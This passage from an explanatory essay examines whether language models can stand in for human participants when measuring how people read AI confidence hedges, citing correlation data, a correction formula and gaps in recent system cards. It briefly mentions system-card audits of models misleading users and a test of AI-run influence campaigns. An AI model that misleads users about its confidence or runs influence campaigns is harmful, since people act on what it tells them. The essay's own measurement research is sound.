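The basic test is still cheap. Band and colleagues paid their human readers $17 an hour. At that rate, a 15-minute test with four arms of 120 people each would cost about $2,000 before bonuses and fees.

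### When can a simulated listener replace people?

A simulated listener can replace people for a given measurement if its error is clearly smaller than the difference the laboratory wants to detect. Existing evidence suggests that simulated listeners are not accurate enough to detect a 5-point difference.

Wang and Hu gave language models the choices from Rel-A.I. In their main comparison, the best model's reliance rates differed from people's by 22.5 points on average. It was off by 8.3 points on the differences between subjects, a larger error than the 4.6 points from assuming that the subject made no difference. Two groups of 50 people would be expected to disagree by about 3.5 points on those differences.

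Some models hardly responded to the hedges. When an answer began with weak language, people relied on it 6% to 15% of the time, depending on the subject, while Phi-3.5 mini relied on it 66% to 93% of the time. Qwen2.5 72B ranked the conditions much as people did, with a correlation of 0.87, but its reliance rates differed from theirs by 31 points. Wang and Hu tested only open models of up to 72 billion parameters, and had to guess which phrase appeared with which question. Stronger models may do better, but a laboratory would have to show this.

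Agreement also depends on the text. Band and colleagues compared the confidence that people and Claude 2 took from the same paragraphs:

| Text from | People and Claude 2 | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| the model without confidence statements | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| the model trained on summaries | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| the model after reinforcement learning | 0.63 | 0.89 |

The figures in the table are correlations. The first row shows only that everyone reads a plain claim as nearly certain. In the last row, people agreed with one another much more than with Claude, although the figures for pairs of people come from only about 50 paragraphs per model.

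The human readers were also unusual. The researchers chose 15 of 117 applicants using unambiguous examples and told them to read literally. They later removed five of the 15, whose agreement with Claude had fallen sharply. Those five may have been careless, or some may have honestly read the hedges differently. Ordinary users may therefore agree with Claude less than the table suggests.

Gani and colleagues found a similar drop for decisiveness. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings correlated with people's at 0.88 for short answers containing a hedge, but only at 0.63 for longer texts. The short-answer test was also easier because the prompt included a ranking of several common hedges. For a smaller version of the model, the short-answer correlation fell from 0.83 when it rated 20 texts at once to 0.44 when it rated them one at a time.

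A high correlation with people's answers wouldn't be enough to validate a simulated listener. One that always answers 15 points higher than people do has a correlation of 1 with them, but still gets the interpretation gap wrong by 15 points.

Research on simulated participants in other experiments supports the same conclusion. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison with 156 published studies. Models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A laboratory that compared two wordings only on simulated listeners could easily see an apparent improvement that no user would notice. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) used a task closer to this one, in which people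 rated political headlines with or without an AI's credibility feedback. Models could show whether an effect existed and in which direction, but not necessarily how large it was or how much it varied between groups. A laboratory studying an interpretation gap usually wants to know its size.

Hullman and colleagues recommend simulated participants for exploring ideas, and a statistical correction based on human data for confirming them. In its simplest form, the correction is

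corrected average = simulated average on all reports + (human average − simulated average on the reports that people also read)

Suppose simulated listeners read 2,000 reports as 76% on average. For a random 150 of these reports, the simulated listeners average 75% and people average 68%. Subtracting this 7-point difference from 76% gives a corrected average of 69%. If the simulated answers correlate with people's at 0.63, using them with the best weighting could reduce the number of people needed by at most about 40%. The reduction would probably be smaller here, because much of the variation comes from people reading the same words differently.

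Simulated listeners are also useful for checking an experiment's questions before real people answer them. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a system that generates 50 simulated participants, each with a biography, and examines their reasoning to see whether they understood a question as the researcher meant it. This could reveal, for example, that "How confident was the AI?" is ambiguous.

### Errors that a simulated listener would hide

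A simulated listener could hide several kinds of misunderstanding:

- **Disagreement between people.** Asking one model 250 times is more like asking one person 250 times than like asking 250 people. The average could be right even if half the public misunderstood the report.
- **A shared private vocabulary.** If the advisor and the simulated listener come from the same model family, both may use "unlikely" for 30%. A listener from another family helps only partly, since the 19 models in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* tended to differ from people in the same direction.
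- **Inattention.** Many people never open a table of definitions, but a model processes it whenever it is in the prompt. Earlier work that *UnexpectedParrots* cites also found that simulated participants can be unrealistically accurate.
- **Prior beliefs.** Models' own views of a claim can distort their readings, and so can people's, but not necessarily on the same claims.

A model's skill as a listener is also weak evidence about its skill as an advisor. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested 14 models on judging and producing language. One task used questions with a false assumption, such as "How old is the current king of France?" Many models were better at recognizing a good reply than at writing one, and a correct judgment didn't reliably predict a correct reply to the same question. The tasks didn't involve probability words, but the results are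 a good reason to test the advisor on the reports it writes.

### What a single session misses

The well test shows how people interpret a model that is new to them. To see what they learn with experience, the laboratory could extend the test to 40 wells, reveal the truth after each one, and compare people's first ten interpretations with their last ten. People might come to understand unfamiliar wording with practice, but they might also stop trusting a reliable 90% after one bad miss. The experiment in *When Should I Trust This?* can't test either possibility, because each person saw only one answer.

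Experts have their own evidence, so the laboratory also has to ask for their probability before they see the report. The laboratory is unlikely to find 250 radiologists for every arm, but if each specialist reads four cases in each of two formats, about 40 specialists could be enough under the earlier assumptions. If the effect of the format varies between specialists by 10 points, the number rises to about 70.

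To test an AI advisor in another language, a laboratory needs listeners who speak that language and reports the model wrote in it. Translating an English report tests the translator's choice of phrase rather than what the model writes when someone asks in Hindi or Polish.

Long documents are harder because readers have to match each degree of confidence to the right claim. In one biography, Band and colleagues' model gives 75% confidence that a designer worked for Ferrari and McLaren, 50% that he worked on cars for three other teams and 90% that he won some awards. It describes whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland as "uncertain". The researchers tested these biographies only with a simulated reader, which used a table of typical meanings for phrases such as "likely". To test human readers, researchers could ask them about a few randomly chosen claims, once with the text on the screen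 and once without it. Errors that readers make only without the text are failures of memory.

Losing $2 in an experiment also can't reproduce the fear of a serious illness. In *When Should I Trust This?*, people were skeptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw. Researchers can't ethically give patients misleading reports, but they can have doctors assess past cases with known outcomes, as Agarwal and colleagues did.

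### What laboratories report now

Developers publish their tests of new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes honesty tests for factual hallucinations, bias toward the model's own work and copying of answers, along with a benchmark called MASK. Its automated audit of the model's behavior has a section on misleading users. None of the card's headings mentions a test of how confident readers think the model is.

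According to the card's summary, Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. The harm from the extra wrong answers depends partly on how sure they sound to the reader, which a count of right and wrong answers doesn't measure.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, opens with the seven things OpenAI considers most important about the safety of the launch. They include cybersecurity, resistance to misuse, alignment and monitoring, but not whether users can tell how sure the model is.

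These companies are familiar with human testing. Anthropic reports human-run evaluations of biological and chemical risks. It also classed a test of AI-run influence campaigns as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated rather than human.
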